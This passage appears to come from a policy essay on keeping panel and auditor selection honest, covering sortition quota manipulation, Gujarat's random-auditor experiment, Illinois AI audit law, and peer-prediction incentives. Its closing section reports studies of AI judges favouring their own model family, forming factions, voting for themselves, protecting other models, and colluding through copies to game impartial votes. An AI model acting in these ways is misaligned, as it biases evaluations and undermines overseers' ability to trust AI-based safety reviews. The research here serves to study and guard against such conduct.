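Even when nobody can influence the draw, people with a stake in the outcome can influence who enters it. Suppose 40 people volunteer for a panel of five, and ten of them favour the industry. These ten have about a 9% chance of winning a majority. Without lying or breaking a rule, companies could then encourage 20 equally qualified people who also favour the industry to volunteer. The industry's supporters would then make up half of the pool, and their chance of a majority would rise to 50%.

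Organisers of citizens' assemblies, which bring together randomly selected members of the public to discuss a policy question, face a similar problem. According to *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024), researchers usually call a selection fair if every member of the population has the same chance of a seat. But organisers can only draw from people who volunteer, and some groups volunteer more than others. They therefore set quotas for characteristics that volunteers report about themselves and could lie about.

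Suppose 100 people volunteer for a panel of ten, and 90 of them are optimistic about AI while ten are worried. The organisers reserve five seats for each group and draw lots within it. An optimist has a 5.6% chance of a seat, and a worried volunteer has a 50% chance. If one optimist claims to be worried, the lie has three effects:

- The liar's own chance rises from 5.6% to 45%.
- Each worried volunteer's chance falls from 50% to 45%.
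- The worried group loses almost half a seat on average to the optimists.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) calls the largest possible effects of these kinds internal, external and composition manipulability.

Volunteers can gain even more by lying when the organisers set quotas for several characteristics at once. The organisers then need an algorithm to choose among the panels that meet all the quotas. One algorithm, Leximin, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Another, Nash, maximises the product of everyone's chances. Both are designed to be fair to volunteers who are hard to place, but Flanigan and her co-authors proved that a liar can exploit this. As the pool grows, a lie can raise a person's chance of selection by almost 100 percentage points.

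Suppose, for example, that a panel of two must include exactly one technical researcher and exactly one person who is worried about catastrophic risk. The volunteers are 101 worried researchers, one worried lawyer and one unworried researcher. If everyone is honest, the only possible panel is the lawyer and the unworried researcher. But if one worried researcher claims to be an unworried lawyer, each of the other 100 can serve, though only alongside the liar. Leximin gives all 101 possible panels the same chance, so the liar's chance of serving rises from zero to 100 in 101.

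Minimising the largest departure from equal chances limits manipulation as well as any algorithm can, but *Maximally Random Sortition* points out that it typically leaves many volunteers with no chance of selection. The paper proves that its algorithm, Maxentropy, resists manipulation equally well under similar assumptions about the pool. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) propose a different compromise called Goldilocks, which is designed to avoid giving anyone too low or too high a chance.

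These theorems describe the worst case. Baharav and Flanigan also relay what organisers have told researchers about volunteers who lie about their characteristics. These volunteers usually seem to want a better chance of being selected or more seats for their group. They tend to claim membership of groups that few volunteers belong to, especially if the claim is hard to check or challenge. They appear to act alone, although Baharav and Flanigan think this could change if assemblies become more politically important.

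An expert panel is easier to protect in one respect, because an authority can check candidates' nationalities, qualifications and employers. Quotas for countries and disciplines are therefore safer than quotas for opinions, since the authority can't check whether someone is really worried about AI. Differences of opinion may still matter more to what the panel concludes.

### Taking the choice away from the party under review

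A company that chooses and pays its own reviewer can reward a favourable report by hiring the reviewer again. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court order required heavily polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year.

The factories hired and paid their own auditors. As safeguards, the court had required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be stripped of their certificates for false reports. Even so, nobody thought the system worked. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

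Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
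3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' received more money. The fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

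Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

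The factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution did not fall significantly. The difference is partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

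The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, and most of the others changed little. This fits the regulator's pattern of penalties. It rarely imposed its harshest penalties on factories slightly over the limit but usually did so on those at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

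The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. There is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, because reported pollution in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. That comparison is weaker than the main experiment because the researchers introduced the bonus for all auditors in the new system at once.

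The parts are also likely to work best together. Auditors who were paid more but faced no risk of a second visit could keep the money and invent the readings. With spot checks but no random assignment, factories could still choose their auditors, so auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If auditors were assigned at random but paid very little, they would have no reason to take proper measurements.

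The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator nevertheless adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now matches auditors to factories, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and factories pay a fixed price.

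India's national rules follow the experiment less closely. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment in one rule, but another refers to audits that a project's owner assigns. The ministry left the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. In Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), environmental policy researcher Debadityo Sinha warns that the agency certifying auditors must also be independent, or it could become "pliant to industry or government pressures". Random assignment offers little protection if a captured agency decides which auditors are eligible.

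### Choosing AI auditors in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, requires audits of companies that train the most computationally demanding models and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 2028, an auditor must check annually whether each company has complied with the law's rules on managing catastrophic risks, and assess its internal controls.

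The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires none of the four parts of the Gujarat system.

| Feature | Gujarat experiment | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer |
| Fee | Fixed, and high enough to cover the work | No set fee, but payment can't depend on the result |
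| Checks on the auditor | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | None required |
| Bonus for accuracy | In the second year | None |

The law contains other safeguards. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor must have relevant expertise and must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit. It can see unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish it, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

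The Illinois law's ban on payment by results covers the fee for this year's audit, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor next year, so an auditor who wants to keep a valuable client has a reason to be gentle. The law is weaker here than Gujarat's old system, which limited how long an auditor could keep the same client. That system also threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their certificates, whereas the civil penalties in the Illinois law apply only to developers.

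AI auditors may have more to lose from a scandal than the small firms that audited Gujarat's factories. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can make auditors more honest, particularly in a market with few firms. But they say recent American experience suggests that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight, even when a few firms dominate.

The state may also find it hard to check the audits itself. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted report, although the developer must keep one. The legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because it exempted any they hold from public records requests.

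California and New York leave developers even more freedom. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that their laws require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but do not require an audit. Independent audits are also under consideration at the federal level. DLA Piper reports that two legislators from different parties have released a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act".

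Illinois could move closer to the Gujarat model with modest changes to its law, which already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it. The legislature could extend that charge to cover audits, have the state draw each developer's auditor from a list of qualified firms, and pay a second firm to repeat part of the work. Tucker and colleagues' proposal that the UN panel's donors pay into a common pool rests on the same principle, that a funder should not be able to reward a particular finding.

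The main practical difficulty is the small number of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few organisations can assess a leading AI developer's safety practices, and some of them already work for such a developer. If only four firms are qualified and three have ties to the developer, a random draw among firms without conflicts can only select the fourth.

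## Can audits or payments make nominations truthful?

An appointing authority can also keep its voting rule and voters but try to discourage dishonest ballots, either by auditing ballots for signs of cheating or by rewarding nominators whose answers seem honest. Olckers and Walsh point out that it can combine either approach with an impartial rule.

### Looking for cheating in the ballots

The simplest audit compares a report with the truth, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated the auditors' readings. When people report on one another, an auditor usually needs some sign of which reports to check. Olckers and Walsh describe a scheme for distributing aid in which the agency investigates if someone claims to be poor but a neighbour says they are rich. This works if neighbours know each other's circumstances perfectly. But experts often disagree honestly about who is competent,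 so their disagreement is poor evidence that anyone lied.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, look for a different clue: rankings that help the people who submitted them more than chance would explain. Their test is for competitions in which each person ranks a few of the other entries. It has four steps:

1. For each reviewer, take the place their own entry reached and subtract the average place it would have reached if they had ranked the others at random. A negative number means the ranking helped its author.
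2. Add up these numbers for all reviewers.
3. Pretend that each reviewer owns a different entry, one they did not review, and calculate the total again. Repeat this with, say, 100 random shuffles.
4. If the real total is lower than at least 95 of the shuffled ones, conclude that some reviewers ranked strategically.

Honest reviewers ignore their own entries, so they would have submitted the same rankings whichever entry was theirs. Their real total should therefore look like the shuffled ones. Stelmakh and colleagues proved that if everyone is honest, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, however the organisers combine the rankings.

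The test cannot prove that an individual voted dishonestly, as A's false vote for C in the chair election shows. That vote put A in first place. If A had named one of the other four at random, A would have come first three times in four and second otherwise, an average place of 1.25. A's ballot therefore scores −0.25. But A would have cast the same ballot and received the same score if A had honestly admired C. Only a total over many people can show that ballots that help the voter are too common to be a coincidence. Stelmakh and colleagues see the test's inability to single people out as an advantage, because it puts no pressure on individuals. They suggest using the test to decide whether a competition has enough cheating to justify an impartial rule.

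To run the test, the organisers need to know who reviewed whom, how each reviewer ranked them and which entries each reviewer has a stake in. A stake can include a colleague's entry, so an authority could test whether nominators favour candidates from their own company. The test also assumes that the organisers assigned reviews at random and that reviewers' honest errors are unrelated to their own entries. The second assumption is doubtful in AI safety, where researchers' own methods probably shape what they think of other people's. Some violations seem harmless, though. In simulations where reviewers with better entries were also better judges, the false alarm rate stayed within the 5% limit.

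The test would not work for the chair election because everyone there considers everyone else, which leaves no unreviewed candidate for the third step. The test suits a large field in which each person assesses only a few others.

To see whether the test catches real manipulation, the researchers had 55 students on a graduate AI course play a ranking game. Each student played as one of 20 players, whose true values ran from 1 to 20, saw the values of four others and ranked those four. The researchers told the students to manipulate the ranking for their own benefit. Their opponents were bots that ranked honestly in the first four rounds and other students in the fifth.

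In the first round, about half the students whose strategy the researchers could identify reversed the true order, which, as noted earlier, does not work. By the fourth, 96% had found a method that works from any position: putting their closest rivals at the bottom and the most distant players at the top. The students needed only a few rounds of feedback to master manipulation, although Olckers and Walsh suggest that complexity may discourage it. Panel members vote less often and get less feedback, so they would probably learn more slowly.

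The researchers then ran the test on random groups of 20 students, with and without an impartial ranking for comparison.

| Round | Detection rate with impartial rankings | Detection rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

Impartial rankings help because the test detects only manipulation that succeeds, and the students had chosen tactics that work against honest opponents. Without impartial rankings, the test measures those tactics against the other students' dishonest ballots, where they often fail. The poor result in the fifth round seems to be due to an unlucky assignment of reviewers, since the test with impartial rankings did much better when the researchers simulated many other assignments.

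An authority that already has impartial rankings of all the candidates may still need nominators, because those rankings can be rough. In simulations, the test still worked when the impartial judges reversed the order of two candidates three places apart about a quarter of the time. A few outsiders might therefore know enough to audit the nominators but not enough to replace them.

All the students were trying to cheat. A real panel might have two or three cheats among many honest members, and those few would be harder to detect. Groups that plan their ballots together add another difficulty. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) notes that colluding reviewers adapt quickly and that no method has proved sufficient on its own.

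### Rewarding agreement: the NSF pilot

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried rewarding its reviewers in 2013, in the 131-proposal pilot mentioned earlier. The pilot followed a scheme for allocating telescope time that Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed in *Telescope time without tears*, after Merrifield received 113 applications to assess in three weeks.

Under the rules in NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*, staff sorted the proposals into groups of about 25 to 40 from the same subfield. Applicants had 30 days to review and rank seven other proposals from their group, and anyone who missed the deadline lost their chance of a grant. Applicants had to rank proposals as they thought the whole group would, "not in the order of his/her personal preference". A proposal earned six points for each first place, five for each second and so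 on, and NSF ranked the group by total points.

Applicants whose rankings matched the group's then received a bonus for their own proposals:

bonus = 2*a* × (24 − *Q*)/24.

Here *Q* is the number of places by which the applicant's ranking differs from the group's, summed over the seven proposals. It is zero for perfect agreement and 24 for a complete reversal. The average gap in score between neighbouring proposals is *a*, so the bonus was worth up to about two places. In NSF's example, a reviewer with *Q* = 18 gains half a place.

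According to *A radical change in peer review*, the pilot saved staff time and money, and the reviews seemed about as good as usual. NSF officials were considering whether to extend it to other programmes. However, the pilot could not show whether the bonus made anyone more honest, because it applied to every applicant.

Merrifield and Saari's scheme was not impartial. Lev and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, which makes an applicant's place depend partly on the ranking they submit. Applicants could also still rise by pushing a rival down. Merrifield and Saari knew that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out a perfect solution, but hoped the bonus would keep applicants from gaining by cheating.

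Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated the rules with 25 proposals, of which 15% win funding. Without a bonus, an applicant with the fifth-best proposal, which just misses out, could raise their chance of funding by up to 30 percentage points by reversing an honest ranking. With the bonus, the same reversal lowered their chance by about eight points. This is good evidence that the bonus discourages one crude form of lying, but they did not test whether subtler lies would still help.

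The bonus did little to stop two people from helping each other. In one simulation, the person who wrote the eighth-best proposal ranked the sixth-best first and reversed the order of the rest. This raised the ally's chance of funding by almost 30 percentage points and lowered the helper's by about 0.3. Good but controversial proposals also did badly, because mixed reviews could lower an excellent proposal's standing but could hardly raise it. Mediocre proposals sometimes benefited from mixed reviews by luck.

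Other funders have since had applicants review one another. At the ALMA telescope in Chile, more than 1,000 reviewers assessed 1,497 proposals in one round, and applicants rated 73% of the comments as helpful (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022, *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*). Competitors can evidently write useful reviews, but a reviewer who writes a helpful comment may still rank the proposal unfairly.

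### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Rewarding agreement gives people a reason to lie when they expect their honest answer to be in the minority. Suppose an authority asks many experts whether B is competent to judge developers' safety claims. B is famous, so 90% of experts have a good impression of B if B is competent, and 60% do even if B is not. Before forming an impression, the experts consider both possibilities equally likely.

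An expert with a good impression then thinks B is 60% likely to be competent and expects 78% of colleagues to have a good impression. An expert with a bad impression thinks B is only 20% likely to be competent, but still expects 66% of colleagues to have a good impression. If the authority pays a fixed sum for agreeing with a random colleague, experts with doubts about B can therefore expect to earn more by hiding them.

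Peer prediction tries to solve this problem by scoring people's reports against other people's in a way that makes honesty pay. In this example, the authority could pay more for agreement on the rarer answer: £14 if an expert and a random colleague both say yes, £36 if both say no, and nothing if they disagree. If the colleagues are honest, each expert can expect:

| Expert's impression of B | Average payment for saying yes | Average payment for saying no |
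|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.78 × £14 = **£10.92** | 0.22 × £36 = £7.92 |
| Bad | 0.66 × £14 = £9.24 | 0.34 × £36 = **£12.24** |

Honesty pays £3 more in both cases. But the authority has to know the percentages to choose the right payments, and it seldom will.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by asking a second question: what share of the others will give each answer? An expert's own answer then scores

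ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean. Experts earn a separate score for accurate predictions. The formula rewards answers that are surprisingly common, meaning more common than the group predicted. This favours honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more company than others expect for them. Experts with doubts about B predict that 34% will say no, while the rest predict 22%.

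Suppose B is not competent. Then 40% of the experts say no, while the average prediction was about 26.2%, so that answer scores ln(0.40/0.262) ≈ 0.42. The other scores are calculated the same way, assuming the group is large and everyone else is honest.

| Answer | Score if B is competent | Score if B is not | Average expected by an expert with a good impression | Average expected by an expert with a bad impression |
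|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.16 | −0.20 | **0.02** | −0.12 |
| No | −0.83 | 0.42 | −0.33 | **0.17** |

Again, each expert does best by answering honestly, even though those with doubts know they are probably in the minority. In 2012, Witkowski and Parkes designed a version for small groups.

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) adapted that version for a field experiment with small businesses in India. They asked entrepreneurs which of their peers would make the best use of a cash grant, and the answers predicted returns well. Grants earned an average return of 9.4% a month overall, but an estimated 24% to 30% a month for those their peers ranked in the top third.

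Olckers and Walsh report that the entrepreneurs distorted their reports in favour of friends and family when the reports could influence who received money. To counter this, the researchers asked people to assess their peers and predict what others would say, and paid them according to the answers. They concluded that simple methods of this kind can restore the incentive to be truthful. This is encouraging because the payments worked against favouritism, which an impartial rule does not prevent. But a small business grant is much less tempting than a say in whether an AI company can sell its main product.

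### Would rewards work for safety panels?

A payment has to outweigh whatever the nominator gains by lying. In the example with B, a top payment of £36 makes honesty worth only £3 more than lying, so the top payment has to be 12 times that gain. If a friendly panel were worth £1 million to a nominator, the authority would have to offer up to £12 million for an honest answer. A developer's stake could be far larger, and the developer could share some of it with a nominator through a job or a contract. Money may also have little effect on an expert who believes the wrong panel would put lives at risk.

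Nominators can also collect the rewards without revealing anything. If everyone in the example says no without considering B at all, they each receive £36, compared with an average of £11.25 for honest answers. Nobody gains by switching to yes, because a lone yes earns nothing. The Bayesian truth serum handles this better. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, that answer is not surprisingly common and scores zero, whereas honest experts can expect a positive score. But a group that agreed to swap yes and no would score as well as an honest one.

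The most worrying case for a safety panel is a member who is penalised for reporting a danger that the others missed. Suppose a reviewer under NSF's rules finds a serious flaw in the group's favourite proposal and ranks it last of seven, but agrees with the group about the order of the rest. The favourite is then six places out and the other six are one place out each, so *Q* is 12. The reviewer's bonus falls from two places to one, even though everyone benefits from the warning.

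The Bayesian truth serum protects some people who give minority answers, but a member who is alone in an answer may still score badly. If one member of a panel of 60 reports a danger, 1.7% of the panel has given that answer. That member scores about 0.5 if the panel predicted, on average, that 1% would give it, but about −1.1 if the average prediction was 5%. In theory, people score higher on average by answering honestly when they treat their own impressions as a clue to what others have seen. A member who knows that everyone else has overlooked the danger has no such reason to expect others to report it, and may score higher by keeping quiet.

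One solution is to collect warnings separately from scores. Merrifield and Saari admitted that their scheme had no place for a decisive objection, for example that someone had already done the research in 1982. They suggested having experts check the winning proposals for such problems. When the Gemini Observatory tested a similar scheme, its review form had a "fatal flaw" box for proposals with grave problems, according to *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014). A form for nominating panel members could include a similar box, and staff could follow up every warning, even if only one person raised it.

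Another option is to score nominators against careful assessments instead of against one another. Olckers and Walsh describe a method for large courses in which an instructor marks a few assignments and has all the students grade them too, without revealing which ones they are. An authority could likewise investigate five of 100 candidates thoroughly and reward nominators for judging those five accurately. A nominator who was alone in criticizing one of the five would then gain if the investigation supported the criticism. But a nominator who lied about only one candidate would have a 95% chance of not being caught, so the penalty would have to be about 20 times the benefit of the lie to deter it.

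Rewards seem most useful alongside an impartial rule, under which nominators who care only about winning a seat gain nothing from either honesty or lying. The £3 advantage in the example would then be enough to make honesty their better choice, provided the authority paid it in money. Rewarding them with a better chance of a seat, as the bonus in NSF's pilot did, would make the rule partial again.

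## Do the guarantees hold when the evaluators are AI models?

AI developers already use language models to judge other models' output, and an appointing authority could use them too. A model could read all 2,600 applications for a panel, and several models could vote on which one among themselves is the safest. Such a model is a learned evaluator, meaning that it learned how to score through training. The case for impartial rules depends on voters reporting honestly once they gain nothing by lying. Many experts may do so, but a model can favour related models even when it has nothing to gain.

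### How strongly do models favour their own output?

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to score its own output, or that of related models, higher than its quality warrants. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that models that were better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. Researchers have since found that much of the early evidence did not separate self-preference from other factors.

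A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so a raw gap between its scores and other judges' scores is weak evidence of bias. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that some judges underrated their own answers by up to 38% relative to other judges, while others overrated theirs by up to 90%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for quality by comparing a judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgment of the same answer.

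A judge that cannot solve a problem may also fail to spot a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took questions that a judge had answered badly and measured how likely it was to vote for its own answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured again. On 50 questions from a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B had a 62% chance of voting for its own wrong answer and about a 43% chance of voting for another model's. Only the difference of 19 percentage points counts as self-preference.

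Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The remaining self-preference tended to be stronger in larger models. On the kind of news summaries used in the 2024 study, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favour models from their own family. Four judges, one from each of four families of open models released in 2024, made 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers, but each judged answers from its own family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available support, compared with an average of 54% from the other three judges. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers just under 50%, compared with 42% from the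 others. Both families therefore gained about 7.6 points from a judge in their own family, although only the Qwen judge would look biased from its own scores alone. All four families gained, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points, and controlling for people's blind ratings of the answers did not reduce the effect.

Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as text from the other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the effect by 61%.

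Newer models may have little self-preference when they don't know who produced the work they are judging. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so no judge could recognise its own writing style. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave most selections one of two neighbouring scores.

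But self-preference returned when the selections were labelled. Telling a judge that a selection was its own, instead of another language model's, raised the score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Real names may work differently, since *UDA* reports that they make large models favour themselves less and small models more. Hiding both labels and names is easy and avoids having to settle how names affect judges.

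These judges may have worse faults than self-preference. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict in 55% of pairs. In *Re-Search* (2026), judges rated their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, but one judge rated all families about 1.2 points higher. An authority can correct for leniency by comparing each judge's scores with that judge's average, and for order effects by showing each pair of answers in both orders.

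### Do panels of different models help?

A mixed panel reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the average model family gained 6.7 points from its own judge. If four judges from different families count equally, the gain falls to about 1.7 points. This gain largely cancels out between families that have a judge on the panel, but a family without one is left at a disadvantage. Even 1.7 points can matter, because the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of one leaderboard was 1.1 points. The choice of judges changed 18.5% of the pairwise results, compared with a panel balanced between the families.

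For some of the latest models, the effect is too small to change their rank. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the novelty of models' outputs, removed the judge from the same company as the model under review. GPT-6 Astra and two other models kept their ranks, and Claude Opus 5.5 moved up. But ranks are a coarse measure, and this is only four models.

Panels can also recognise good models fairly well. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 models write questions, answer them and grade one another. When they used the same grading method on a truthfulness test with known answers, peer grades had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, compared with only 0.54 for self-grades. This supports excluding self-grades, as an impartial rule would.

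Panels do less well when there is no answer key. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had six models rank one another's answers, including their own, and compared the results with people's preferences. On a set of general questions, the best method of combining the rankings had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking, compared with 0.31 for the best single judge. Agreement was strongest in mathematics and weaker in creative writing. Many judgements about AI safety also lack an answer key, so the good results on factual tests may not carry over to them.

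### When a model's vote affects its own result

In most of these studies, the scores had no consequences for the judge. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, had four models answer difficult science questions and then vote on whose answer should win. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 81% of the time when the answers were anonymous and 88% of the time when they carried names. With names shown, its share of wins also rose from 30% to 41%, and the share of questions that ended in a tie rose from 14% to 23%.

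A model that votes for its own answer may be honest, because it has just worked that answer out and has reason to believe it. But a model's name does not make its answer better, so showing the names should not have changed the votes. Showing models the earlier votes made them favor answers that already had votes. The answer with the first vote won 68% of the time instead of 54%.

Models also form factions without any reward for it. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 models elect a leader or vote members out. Each group succeeded or failed together, so no model gained from supporting its own family. Yet the groups split along family labels in all 24 configurations where the models could see labels, and in none of the 12 where they could not. Even when the researchers shuffled the labels among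 the models or replaced them with colours, the factions followed the labels. In cooperative tasks, visible labels reduced the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

Consequences for others can also affect an AI evaluator's judgment. In *Context Over Content* (2026), judges who were told that their verdicts would have consequences generally flagged unsafe answers less often, with relative declines of 7% to 30%. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes act to protect other models without being told to.

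None of these experiments tested whether a model would mark down its closest rival to win, as A did in the chair election. An authority should not assume that models won't do this. If developers train a model to win such votes, training will reinforce any behavior that helps it win.

### Who counts as the same voter?

An authority can use an impartial rule only if it knows which ballot belongs to each candidate. This is obvious when the candidates are people, but less obvious when they are AI models, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model.

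Suppose five evaluators choose one of themselves to lead a safety review. P1, P2 and P3 are copies of one model, and Q and R are two other models. Each evaluator names one other on a ballot. The authority then draws one ballot at random and appoints the evaluator named on it. All of them except Q think Q is the best, and Q thinks R is the best of the others.

| Voter | Honest ballots | Copies name each other |
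|---|---|---|
| P1 | Q | **P2** |
| P2 | Q | **P3** |
| P3 | Q | **P1** |
| Q | R | R |
| R | Q | Q |
| Chance that a copy wins | 0 | 3/5 |
| Chance that Q wins | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Chance that R wins | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The rule is impartial if each copy counts as a separate voter, because P1's chance of winning depends only on P3's ballot, P2's only on P1's, and P3's only on P2's. But together the copies have raised their model's chance from zero to 60%, so the rule gives no protection if their developer cares only that some copy wins.

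The authority can fix this by treating the three copies as one voter and one candidate, P, whose ballot must name Q or R. P can then win only if Q or R names it, so P's own ballot no longer affects its chance of winning. If P names Q, Q wins with probability 2/3 and R with probability 1/3.

This repair can lose information. Suppose Q and R are the only serious candidates, and each copy runs its own tests and has an independent 70% chance of identifying the better one. A majority of the three copies is right 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy. The copies could pool their results before casting their joint ballot, but that ballot would still count for no more than R's. Merging the copies loses no information if they all make the same mistakes.

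The authority also has to decide how closely related two models must be to count as one. Merging whole families, or perhaps everything from one company, seems sensible because Awuni and colleagues' judges favoured other models from their own family. But a wide definition soon leaves too few voters. If the five evaluators came from only two companies, the two merged voters could only name each other, so their ballots would not reflect merit. The authority could instead put related models in one cluster that judges only outsiders, as organisers can do with co-authors. This keeps more of the ballots but requires enough unrelated models to judge that cluster.

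Copies of a model can distort a result even if they never vote. The theorems assume a fixed list of candidates, but anyone with access to a model may be able to enter it again under another name. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines this tactic in rankings based on users' choices between pairs of models and calls it "strategic nomination", voting theorists' term for changing who the candidates are.

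Suppose X wins 30% of its comparisons with Y and 90% of its comparisons with a weak model, W, while Y wins 60% of its comparisons with W. Y leads with an average win rate of 65%, against 60% for X. If X's supporters enter a copy of W, X's average rises to 70% and Y's falls to 63%, so X takes the lead although no user has changed their mind. Counting W and its copy as one model restores Y's lead.

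### Habits and shared errors

Even with the copies merged, an impartial rule removes only the incentive to vote for one's own advantage. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study and the voters in Del Giudice and colleagues' games had nothing to gain, but they still favoured related models. An impartial rule would have kept each model's ballot from affecting its own chance of selection, but it probably would not have removed a bias that came from training.

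Hiding identities deals with the habit more directly. It eliminated the factions in Del Giudice and colleagues' groups and takes almost no effort. But it can't hide a familiar style, so it probably works less well when models judge long written answers than when they vote on names.

Models may also coordinate on a scale people could not manage. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident in which about 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles nobody had designed. Impartial rules don't prevent such coordination, and Alon and colleagues' result on collusion, described earlier, suggests that no voting rule can prevent it without losing most of its value.

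Honest, independent models can still make the same mistakes. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested AI judges in several languages and found that the five best agreed more with one another (0.46) than with people (0.28), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Inconsistent human ratings may explain part of the gap. But judges from different model families agreed about as much as judges from the same family, which suggests that recruiting models from several companies does not make their errors independent.

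Correlated errors greatly reduce what a large panel is worth. If *N* equally good judges make errors that have correlation *r* with one another, their average score is only as accurate as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With *r* = 0.5, 12 judges are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is ever worth more than two. Twelve nominations may then be little better evidence of merit than two. A rule with a high approximation ratio α does not correct this, as the earlier example of the overrated professor showed.

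### Using an outside prediction

The rules considered so far use only the ballots. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (2025), Cembrano and colleagues also use a guess, from an expert or from a model that isn't voting, about who has the most nominations. They were motivated partly by proposals to have AI systems vote on one another's alignment and destroy those that fail. They call it naive to expect a system to report honestly on others if doing so reduces its own chance of survival.

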